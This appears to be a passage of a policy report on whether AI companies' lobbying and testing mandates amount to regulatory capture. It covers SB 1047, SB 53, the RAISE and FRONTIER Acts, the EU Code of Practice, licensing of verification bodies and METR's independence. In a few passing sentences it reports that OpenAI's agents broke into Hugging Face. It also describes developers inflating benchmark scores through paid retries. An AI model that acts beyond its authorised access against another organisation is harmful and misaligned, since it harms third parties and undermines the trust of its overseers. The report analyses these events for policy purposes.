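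GovAI reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable, which was widely available, and Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such unpredictability also makes it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks.

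The episode does not support the claim that government action favours large laboratories, since the order applied to Anthropic, one of the largest. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that such presidential action is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A company could plan for a law with published criteria and a deadline, but under this order Anthropic's customers lost access to a working product.

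The order could work because Anthropic controlled its models. If the company had published Fable's weights, it could have closed its own service, but foreign users would have kept their copies. European developers who worry about losing access therefore have a reason to prefer open weights. American officials have the opposite incentive, because they can restrict an open model only before its release.

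### Releases nobody sees

Release counts omit models that developers decided not to publish. A small company that cancels an open model because it cannot afford an evaluation usually makes no announcement. A company that withholds a model's weights for commercial reasons has little reason to correct people who blame regulation.

The UK offers a partial remedy, because it has nearly the same privacy law as the EU but no AI Act. Let E be the share of releases that developers delay or withhold in the EU, and U the same share in the UK. The effect of the Act is then roughly

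(E after − E before) − (U after − U before)

Suppose the EU's share rose from 10 to 14 percent after August 2026, while the UK's rose from 6 to 8 percent. The EU's share would have risen by 2 points more than the UK's, and that difference would be the estimate of the Act's effect. The method assumes that nothing else changed differently in the two places, which is doubtful if EU privacy regulators become stricter or more lenient than British ones. It also fails for a company like Tencent that excludes both the EU and the UK.

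A researcher would need to count open and closed models separately, and treat a licence that excludes Europeans as a withheld release even if the files remain easy to download. Comparing model sizes would also help, because the EU's duty to evaluate normally begins at 10^25 training operations, while privacy law applies at any size. Exclusions concentrated among the largest models would therefore suggest that the AI Act was the cause. The exclusions by Meta and Tencent so far do not show that pattern.

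None of this would reveal a model that a company kept closed everywhere. Evidence on those decisions has to come from inside companies, through interviews, court documents or published reasons. Patience reports that Meta is setting up an independent board to govern its model releases. If the board published its reasons for keeping a model closed, outsiders could see whether the decision was due to the cost of testing, a test result or the loss of sales.

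## What AI companies have lobbied for

Companies seldom explain why they kept a model private, but their lobbying is better documented. They write to legislators, register positions on bills, pay lobbyists and work through trade groups. If the largest developers wanted testing mandates as a barrier to entry, as Marc Andreessen suggested in 2023, one would expect them to have supported strict mandates and opposed exemptions for smaller rivals.

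The table gives the companies' public positions. "Not registered" means that the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the company on neither side. A dash means that the letters, analyses and press reports discussed below record no position, though the company may have lobbied privately.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
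|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought a lighter Act; signed the Code | Not registered; some praise, no endorsement | Welcomed the amended version | Supports its audits, not the whole bill |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Signed the Code | Supported | Criticised the fines; welcomed the amended version | Wants Congress to require transparency and audits |
| Google | Opposed | Sought changes to the Act; signed the Code | Not registered; preferred federal law | — | — |
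| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign the Code | Not registered; some praise, no endorsement | — | — |
| Microsoft | — | Signed the Code | Not registered | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | — | Not registered; objected publicly | Opposed | — |
| Main trade groups | Opposed | CCIA's European arm criticised the Code | Opposed, or opposed unless amended | — | CCIA wants one national standard |

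### Opposition to the strictest bill

SB 1047 is the best test of the barrier-to-entry theory, because it made no exception for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. OpenAI opposed the bill, and in August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that Congress and federal agencies should handle the risks of frontier models, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google, Meta and the main trade groups also opposed it, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Meta had an interest in that request because it published the Llama models and the bill covered some derivatives.

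Anthropic took a middle position on California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes another part of his response, in which he called the "nascency" of the science of evaluation "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

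Although OpenAI has supported AI regulation in general, it has reportedly opposed a particular rule. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency. A few weeks later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

Google asked the EU in 2021 to make clear that open-source software was outside the AI Act. The final text contains an exemption, which Yew and Judge present as a win for Google. But GitHub, Hugging Face and several non-profit open-source groups asked for similar relief in 2023, and the exemption now helps university groups more than Google, so it is a poor example of capture.

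Smaller companies also lobbied to weaken European rules. In late 2023 Mistral, then a young start-up, supported the French government in opposing binding duties on general-purpose models. In July 2025 its chief executive joined the heads of ASML, Airbus and other European companies in asking for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act. Mistral still signed the Code of Practice that month.

### How California's second bill became lighter

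The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists more than 50 supporters of the bill, mostly unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them, although a few small AI companies, such as Elicit, also supported it. The opponents were all business associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

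OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear on either list, but Google and Meta belong to CCIA, so their absence does not make them neutral. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the lists may overstate the final opposition. *SB 53*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, reports that OpenAI and Meta acknowledged some good points in the bill without endorsing it, while Andreessen Horowitz called its burdens excessive. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted Congress to block state AI laws altogether (preemption).

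The letter from the three trade groups contains the best evidence for the critics' claim about barriers to entry. The groups objected that SB 53 concentrated on large developers and wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies, such as DeepSeek, could build equally dangerous models. Groups that represent some of the largest technology companies were asking a legislature to drop an exemption for their members' smaller competitors.

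Their argument was more than a pretext. They had also made it about SB 1047, and the expert group that Newsom had appointed warned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, for the same reason. Still, opponents may point out a gap in a bill to stop the bill, without wanting the gap closed. Legislators kept the revenue threshold.

They gave the industry a great deal elsewhere. The committee says that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but does not say which group asked for which change. The main changes were:

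- They removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models confidential and send the state only summaries.
- They removed contractors, including outside testers, from the whistleblower protections.
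- They replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with an annual report to the legislature.

The higher threshold helped mid-sized challengers. Most of the other changes helped the largest developers, which would otherwise have had to hire auditors and publish the assessments. None of these changes made it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

Anthropic gave a different reason why a large developer might like the law in its letter of support. It argued that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did, and that competition might otherwise tempt laboratories to cut back their safety work. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little extra to do when the law requires one. Rivals that have done less must do more, but SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers. Anthropic also praised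 the exemption for smaller companies, which the trade groups had attacked.

Companies' positions were similarly mixed in New York. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that the RAISE Act's multimillion-dollar fines might punish minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz publicly attacked the bill. After Governor Hochul negotiated lower fines and lighter duties, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

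### September 2026

Before the summer of 2026, the leading developers mostly preferred voluntary testing. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government give AI companies regulatory relief in return for cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). In September 2025, Hersey reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American testing bodies, and interpreted this as part of an effort to avoid strict rules.

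OpenAI changed its position after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 9, 2026, it publicly called for mandatory national safety rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supported the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act but not the whole bill.

In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. He also proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices, with badges and company laptops. Within a day, Altman promised the same access. Amodei wrote that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them.

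David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied the following Friday. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, quotes him in Townhall as telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Sacks also disputed that METR, the evaluation organisation Amodei had suggested, was independent, and wrote that a regulatory framework on the companies' own terms would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

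Sacks had accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's essay, in a complaint about state laws. He is also a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies. Neither fact makes him wrong, and his antitrust argument is stronger than his general charge. An agreement among the leading companies to release models more slowly would directly reduce competition, and could harm customers even if no law kept anyone out of the market. A legal duty to test does not require such an agreement.

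Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied between July and September for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Whether that is worrying depends on what they could share. The public would probably benefit if one laboratory warned the others about a new way to steal model weights, but if they exchanged release dates or prices, the exemption would protect the kind of cooperation that Sacks described.

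Erickson also argued that Amodei had left out product liability, which grows with what a product does, whereas audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb. He disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column at his request. The record gives his argument some support. The largest developers fought SB 1047, which threatened heavy penalties after serious harm, and found it easier to accept laws that mainly require disclosure. But his point about fixed costs assumes that Congress would make start-ups pay for audits, and the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold exempts most of them.

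### The accord and the new Congress

On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord does not fit the barrier-to-entry theory well, since a voluntary promise by six large companies adds no cost for a newcomer. But companies that expected a stricter law would have a good reason to sign such an accord. The signatories remained subject to existing law, and Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.

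In November Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, which makes more state AI laws likely.

That month, Representative Trahan removed from the FRONTIER Act what much of the industry had wanted most, an override of stricter state laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the original FRONTIER Act.

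At a panel on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, presented preemption as a means to an end, and Keith quotes him as asking whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". As an example of conflicting rules, Schruers cited online safety law, where some states require age checks and also restrict the personal data a company would need to carry them out. The frontier laws in California and New York barely affect small businesses, so his concern for smaller firms is a better argument for uniform rules for ordinary websites than for preempting state rules on dangerous capability evaluations.

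### Money for lobbyists and candidates

During the dispute, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

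Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying between July and September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each and $5.79 million in total. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent from a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference between the two totals to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, more than any other large technology company.

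On these figures, Anthropic, the company most willing to support state and federal rules, spent about $5.6 million in nine months, roughly 50% more than OpenAI's $3.75 million. Very little of this spending can be attributed to testing mandates. Anthropic's filing also covers children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), OpenAI's filing covers copyright, cybersecurity evaluations and safety oversight, and the company contacted Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration and other departments. Exame notes that the disclosures do not show whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause, or whether it succeeded.

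Lobbying also has a fixed cost. Anthropic spent about as much on it in one quarter as the $2 million that this report used earlier as a yearly testing budget. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold, with $17 million a year, would have to spend about an eighth of its annual revenue to match that. Small developers can write to a committee for free, but they usually rely on investors or trade groups to argue for them in Washington, and the trade groups must also satisfy larger members.

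AI companies and investors have funded election groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It supports candidates who favour a light national framework and chose as its first target Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to a separate committee focused on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

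Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that wants more oversight, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation makes this an exaggeration, but the opening sums favoured opponents of state rules by at least five to one. These sums are early commitments, not what either side had spent by election day. Two leading laboratories had ties to opposing campaigns, which would be odd if they were working together to obtain a protective law. However, Brockman gave his own money, and his choice of committee does not establish OpenAI's corporate position.

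### What researchers have found

Lobbying disclosures miss most of the ways companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and asked what regulatory capture would look like, who was influencing policy and how. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems officials consider. The experts also mentioned direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), the status officials attach to industry figures (7) and influence through the media (7).

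The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. This concern is closer to the weakening of SB 53 than to the cartel Andreessen described. The study records the beliefs of 17 selected experts, so its counts show which channels they notice, not how well each channel works.

Yew and Judge argue that safety practices can affect regulation, but they do not measure the effect. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technical methods of avoiding a law and efforts to change it, and apply the distinction to evaluations. In their account, companies describe their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this level, we will add these safeguards", but describe the science as too young for binding rules. Together, the two claims encourage governments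 to fund research and accept the voluntary promises.

OpenAI's 2023 response to a government consultation and Amodei's 2024 comments on SB 1047 both fit this description. But the two claims can be consistent, because a laboratory may have a reliable test for one kind of cyberattack and no good test for whether a model will deceive its developers. Yew and Judge accept that the practices may also provide protection. On their account, companies would have kept resisting mandatory audits, so OpenAI's reversal in September 2026 counts against it. Their account could still hold if the mandate only required each company to follow its own framework, which is most of what SB 53 does.

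Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that companies and others submit to federal agencies. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 AI-related consultations and removed short and duplicate ones, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations from each comment and checked the results against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, allowing for the length of the comments and for differences between organisations and consultations.

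Businesses cited sources less often than any other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations. Self-citation was common in every group, and 38 organisations of several types accounted for more than half of it.

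Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. A short comment from a company can still be influential, especially if its lobbyists have already met the officials. The "business" group includes every kind of company that commented, so the results do not show whether OpenAI or Google behaved differently. The researchers could not determine whether any citation changed a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

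### Three explanations for the record

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the strictest American bill, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies. These positions conflict with the simplest theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that the largest companies will support strict rules and want them to apply to smaller rivals. The best evidence for the theory is that trade groups objected to the SB 53 exemption and Altman asked for licences in 2023, but neither position became law. Amodei's wish for companies to cooperate on the pace of development could become stronger evidence if Congress granted a broad antitrust exemption.

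The record better fits corrosive capture, in which industry weakens rules. Legislators removed audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections, and industry pressure led to their removal from RAISE, while Illinois kept its own. Meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test would still take evidence that the public lost something worth its cost. Removing contractors from whistleblower protection looks like such a loss, because outside testers may see problems that employees do not report. Raising the revenue threshold does not look like one, at least to someone who wants to protect small developers.

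Sincere concern about danger explains some of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic supported a state law that its trade-group allies resisted, offered evaluators access to its offices and financed candidates who might regulate it. It used money or political goodwill to do these things, and could have done less if it had only wanted publicity. But Anthropic also resisted detailed duties in 2024, and it gains from a reputation for safety. OpenAI changed its position after a serious failure of its own, which could have altered its view of the risk or made opposing regulation harder to defend.

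Most large companies have acted as though they wanted one light federal rule instead of many state rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to block state laws, and the trade groups have repeated the request at almost every stage. The original FRONTIER Act offered roughly that, preempting state laws in return for audits and incident reports. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

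CCIA's figures show why companies dislike separate state laws, but not much about testing. Its chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and the 131 laws cover many subjects. Only California and New York passed frontier laws that year, and the two are similar.

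This explanation fits the first three companies better than it fits Anthropic, which told California legislators that it preferred federal rules but would not wait for them. Trahan's new bill offers a way to test the explanation, because it keeps the audits and removes most of the preemption. A company that supported audits mainly to get preemption should now lose interest, while one that thinks audits are necessary should still support them. If a leading laboratory asked Congress to extend audits to companies spending well below $1 billion, it would be acting as the capture theory predicts.

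### What a company's change of side can show

Most large firms opposed SB 1047 early on, which is good evidence that they did not write it for their own benefit. Their opposition also implies that they expected to lose more from the bill than they would gain if it weakened their competitors.

Large AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not show that the bill was harmless to small firms. Small firms could still have lost more in proportion to their size, and both groups would then have opposed the bill, as OpenAI and many start-up investors did. Critics and supporters of the bill therefore read too much into the large companies' lobbying when they treated it as a guide to who would suffer most.

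Later support is harder to interpret because both the law and the companies had changed. OpenAI opposed a 2024 bill that carried heavy state penalties and made developers responsible for derivatives of their models. In 2026 it supported audits in a bill that had higher thresholds and no general shutdown requirement, and that then included protection from new state rules. By that time three states had frontier laws, OpenAI had grown much larger, and its agents had attacked another company. Any of these could explain the change. A larger company can spread the cost of an audit more easily, but it also has more to lose from an accident.

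The change shows that OpenAI now expects to be better off with some national mandate than with the likely alternatives, but not whether the company is worried about catastrophe, state legislatures, competitors or all three. Internal planning documents could separate these motives, especially any that estimate how a rule would affect named rivals. The companies' written requests for amendments when the new Congress takes up Trahan's bill could also do so, because each request would identify a clause and the firms that would gain from it.

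## Who writes the standards and licenses the testers

Every frontier AI law leaves most technical detail to others. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them under standardised protocols but does not contain any. Someone else has to decide which harms to test for, how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities, and what results should worry a regulator.

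Small choices in a testing standard can change both the result and the cost. A model's score can shift with the wording of the questions, and even between identical runs, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and Interface. If a standard requires ten runs instead of one, the computing bill is ten times as high. A standard can also favour certain developers by specifying the method their engineers already use.

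### The European Code and the standards committees

The EU normally asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn broad rules into technical standards. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain that this can take years, too slow for duties that began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office therefore organised the Code of Practice to fill the gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting through four rounds over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and governments contributed.

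The Code is much more specific than the Act. A provider has to define its danger thresholds in advance, test the model at set points in development, compare the results with the thresholds and send the AI Office a report. Soder and Prović expect a company that complies another way might face closer scrutiny, so most providers have a strong reason to follow the Code.

Participants had unequal access to the drafters, because the AI Office arranged separate workshops where model providers met the experts. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that this gave large companies a privileged channel, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. The separate workshops were defensible because the providers would have to run the tests, but they left out companies still planning their first large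 model, to which the Code would later apply.

Earlier drafts of the Code protected whistleblowers. The final text only refers to an existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović think would probably not cover employees in the United States. Whoever asked for it, the change relieved American laboratories of a duty without making entry harder for newcomers. Outsiders could spot the change because the AI Office had published the drafts.

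CEN and CENELEC have meanwhile continued their own work in a joint committee on AI, mainly on standards for high-risk applications. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and reported that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies. The count does not distinguish frontier laboratories from other companies, such as makers of medical software. Soder and Prović identify a more direct problem for small developers: standards bodies may charge participation fees that exclude them.

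### The laboratories' own manual

In the United States, the leading laboratories have written much of the available guidance themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the Forum began publishing technical reports on how to implement a safety framework, covering capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. The reports draw mainly on the members' own practice and describe automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that compare people who use a model with people who do not.

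No law requires a developer to follow these reports, but the FRONTIER Act could give them more weight. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". An official looking for a widely accepted industry approach would probably start with the Forum. Its members could point to their existing methods, while a developer with an unusual model or a different way of testing would have to justify its approach.

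The bill does not name the Forum, though, and also counts national and international approaches. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, after inviting public comment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rulemaking power "narrow", but the minimum requirements would determine how much testing a framework has to include. A free manual also saves newcomers some of the work of developing their own procedures. The Forum's influence becomes a barrier only if officials treat its members' methods as the only acceptable ones.

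### How Commerce would license assessors

The bill would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the largest developers would have to hire. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting problems. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods.

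The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it gives no method for weighing the two. The first few IVOs would therefore greatly influence what the law means in practice, since the department would already have seen their plans when it judged later applicants.

After each IVO report, due at least every six months, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but it could not block a release itself. In an opinion article, a member of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves" (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth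 behind AI debate*). The July bill is closer to an inspection of how a carmaker runs its safety department, because an IVO could test models but its legal task is to judge the company's framework, governance and safeguards.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan changed this part of the proposal considerably over the summer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft would have had CAISI certify the IVOs and required all large developers to hire one. The July bill limits the hiring requirement to developers in its highest tier. The leaders' mid-sized challengers would therefore not have to hire an IVO, although they would still need a yearly audit.

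The new office may not be able to do all this work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions, without a budget or special hiring powers. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Without its own experts, the office would have to rely on industry for advice about whom to license. The July version gives a small staff six months to write three major sets of rules, though Congress could still add the money and Trahan is rewriting the bill.

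### Few assessors and long queues

amuse on X compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. In such a city, the shortage would stop construction as effectively as a ban. The newsletter fears that a large AI company would keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a small laboratory waited. It also worries that an assessor might reject a developer without explaining why.

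The second fear does not fit the July bill well. An IVO could not refuse a release, and its report would have to list every deficiency it found and any corrections it recommended. The developer would then publish a redacted copy.

The fear of queues is better founded, but for a different group of companies, those subject to the yearly audit. The bill delays the IVO requirement until a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client, whereas the audit deadlines would apply even if no auditor was available. Auditors would not need a licence, but they would need experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, which few organisations have.

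Suppose three organisations do both kinds of work and can each complete six reviews a year, or 18 in total. Five of the largest developers would together need ten IVO reports and five audits, leaving capacity for three more reviews. If eight developers in the tier below also needed audits, five of them would miss the deadline, however low the fee, and would risk the bill's daily fines.

Slow licensing could make this worse. If the Commerce Department took three years to license an IVO, the largest companies would not need one until the fourth year, but their smaller rivals would need auditors after the first year. The Government Accountability Office's first yearly report on the IVO market would come a year after enactment, when the audits were already due, and the bill does not require it to cover the unlicensed auditors that smaller rivals would use. Extending the report to those auditors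 and delaying the audit duty until enough auditors existed would remove much of the problem.

amuse on X also proposes that assessors publish their waiting times, and that developers be able to take evidence from one assessor to another, so that changing firms does not mean repeating a year's work. The bill requires neither. Published waiting times would be cheap and would show quickly whether the critics were right.

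### Regulatory markets

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to increase the supply of assessors and limit capture. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, traces the idea to a proposal for "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic made in April 2023. They had published an earlier version in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI.

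In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete on price and quality. The government checks whether they achieve the required result and withdraws the licences of those that do not.

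Licensing several private regulators could limit capture because no single agency would write all the detailed rules. A company that won over one regulator would not control the others, and the captured one could lose its licence. Officials would also need less technical knowledge, since counting accidents is easier than judging a car's design. King adds that developers would avoid an assessor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

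But developers might also avoid a strict assessor. An assessor that depends on the companies it judges has a reason to please them. Even amuse on X, which wants more competition, accepts that developers could shop for an agreeable evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. IVOs would also have few potential clients, and an IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

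Hadfield and Clark answer that the government should watch results, but this works better for car accidents than for catastrophic AI risks. If a disaster is rare, an assessor can do poor work for years before anything goes wrong. Commerce Department officials would therefore have to judge the IVOs' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. They might also hesitate to withdraw a licence, because if there were only three IVOs, closing one could leave its clients without an assessor.

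Fathom (2026) praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable for their results. The government could revoke an IVO's licence, but the bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection could attract more assessors, who might otherwise struggle to get insurance, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty for careless work.

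### A simulation of evaluator capture

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI models, because experiments on real assessors would be difficult. Six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 simulated months. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others language models make their decisions.

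To study capture, the researchers turned the evaluator into a company that sells services to the developers it ranks. A developer can pay for several attempts at a test and publish only the best score. Paying also gives it an early idea of how new tests will be scored. If a model's scores vary around a true average μ with standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average be roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

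For ten attempts, this approximation gives a gain of 2.1σ, but the exact gain for normally distributed scores is about 1.5σ. If σ is 2 points, ten attempts raise the published score by about 3 points without any improvement in the model. The researchers give the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4.

Results on market concentration were mixed. The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and less for a more divided market. In 30 comparisons that used fixed rules, selling access raised this sum by 0.041 on average, but chance alone could plausibly explain the increase. In the two comparisons that used language models, the sum fell by 0.029. In both of those, selling access also widened the gap between the developers' published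 scores and how well their models served customers. The researchers treat all these results as suggestive.

These findings are too weak to support either side of the debate. The simulated evaluator sells places on a ranking rather than carrying out assessments under a government licence. It has no competitors, so the simulation cannot test whether competition among assessors limits capture. Developers also cannot enter or leave the market. The result on paid retries is more useful, because an IVO that let clients repeat a test until they passed would overstate their safety in the same way.

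### Is METR independent?

METR avoids the problem of depending on paying clients, but David Sacks still disputed its independence in September, alleging that it is too close to Anthropic's staff and investors.

The field is so small that some ties between testers, developers and government are easy to find. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. In 2023 Christiano became one of the first trustees of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. He left in 2024 to join the government institute that became CAISI, and the LessWrong post reports that he has recently left CAISI too. METR also has a tie to OpenAI, where its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work. These ties do not show that METR has softened a finding.

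METR relies on donations and says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please a client. But an evaluator that depends on companies for voluntary access still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and a ban on fees does not cover donations from people who own shares in an AI company. A full list of donors, with any stakes that they or METR's staff hold in AI companies, would answer the charge about investors more directly.

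The FRONTIER Act would not fully settle the question either. It would bar a yearly auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and bar fees that depend on the result, but neither rule would clearly exclude an auditor whose main donor owned shares in the client. IVOs would face broader rules requiring them to report their sources of funding and examine their staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

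Strict rules on independence would also reduce the number of assessors. King wants former engineers from the large AI companies, who have the most experience and the most connections, to set up IVOs. If the department excluded everyone who had recently worked for a leading laboratory or held shares in one, it might have almost nobody to license. It could instead require people to sell their shares and not assess their former employers, which would deal with the worst conflicts without losing their knowledge.

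### Do only the laboratories know how?

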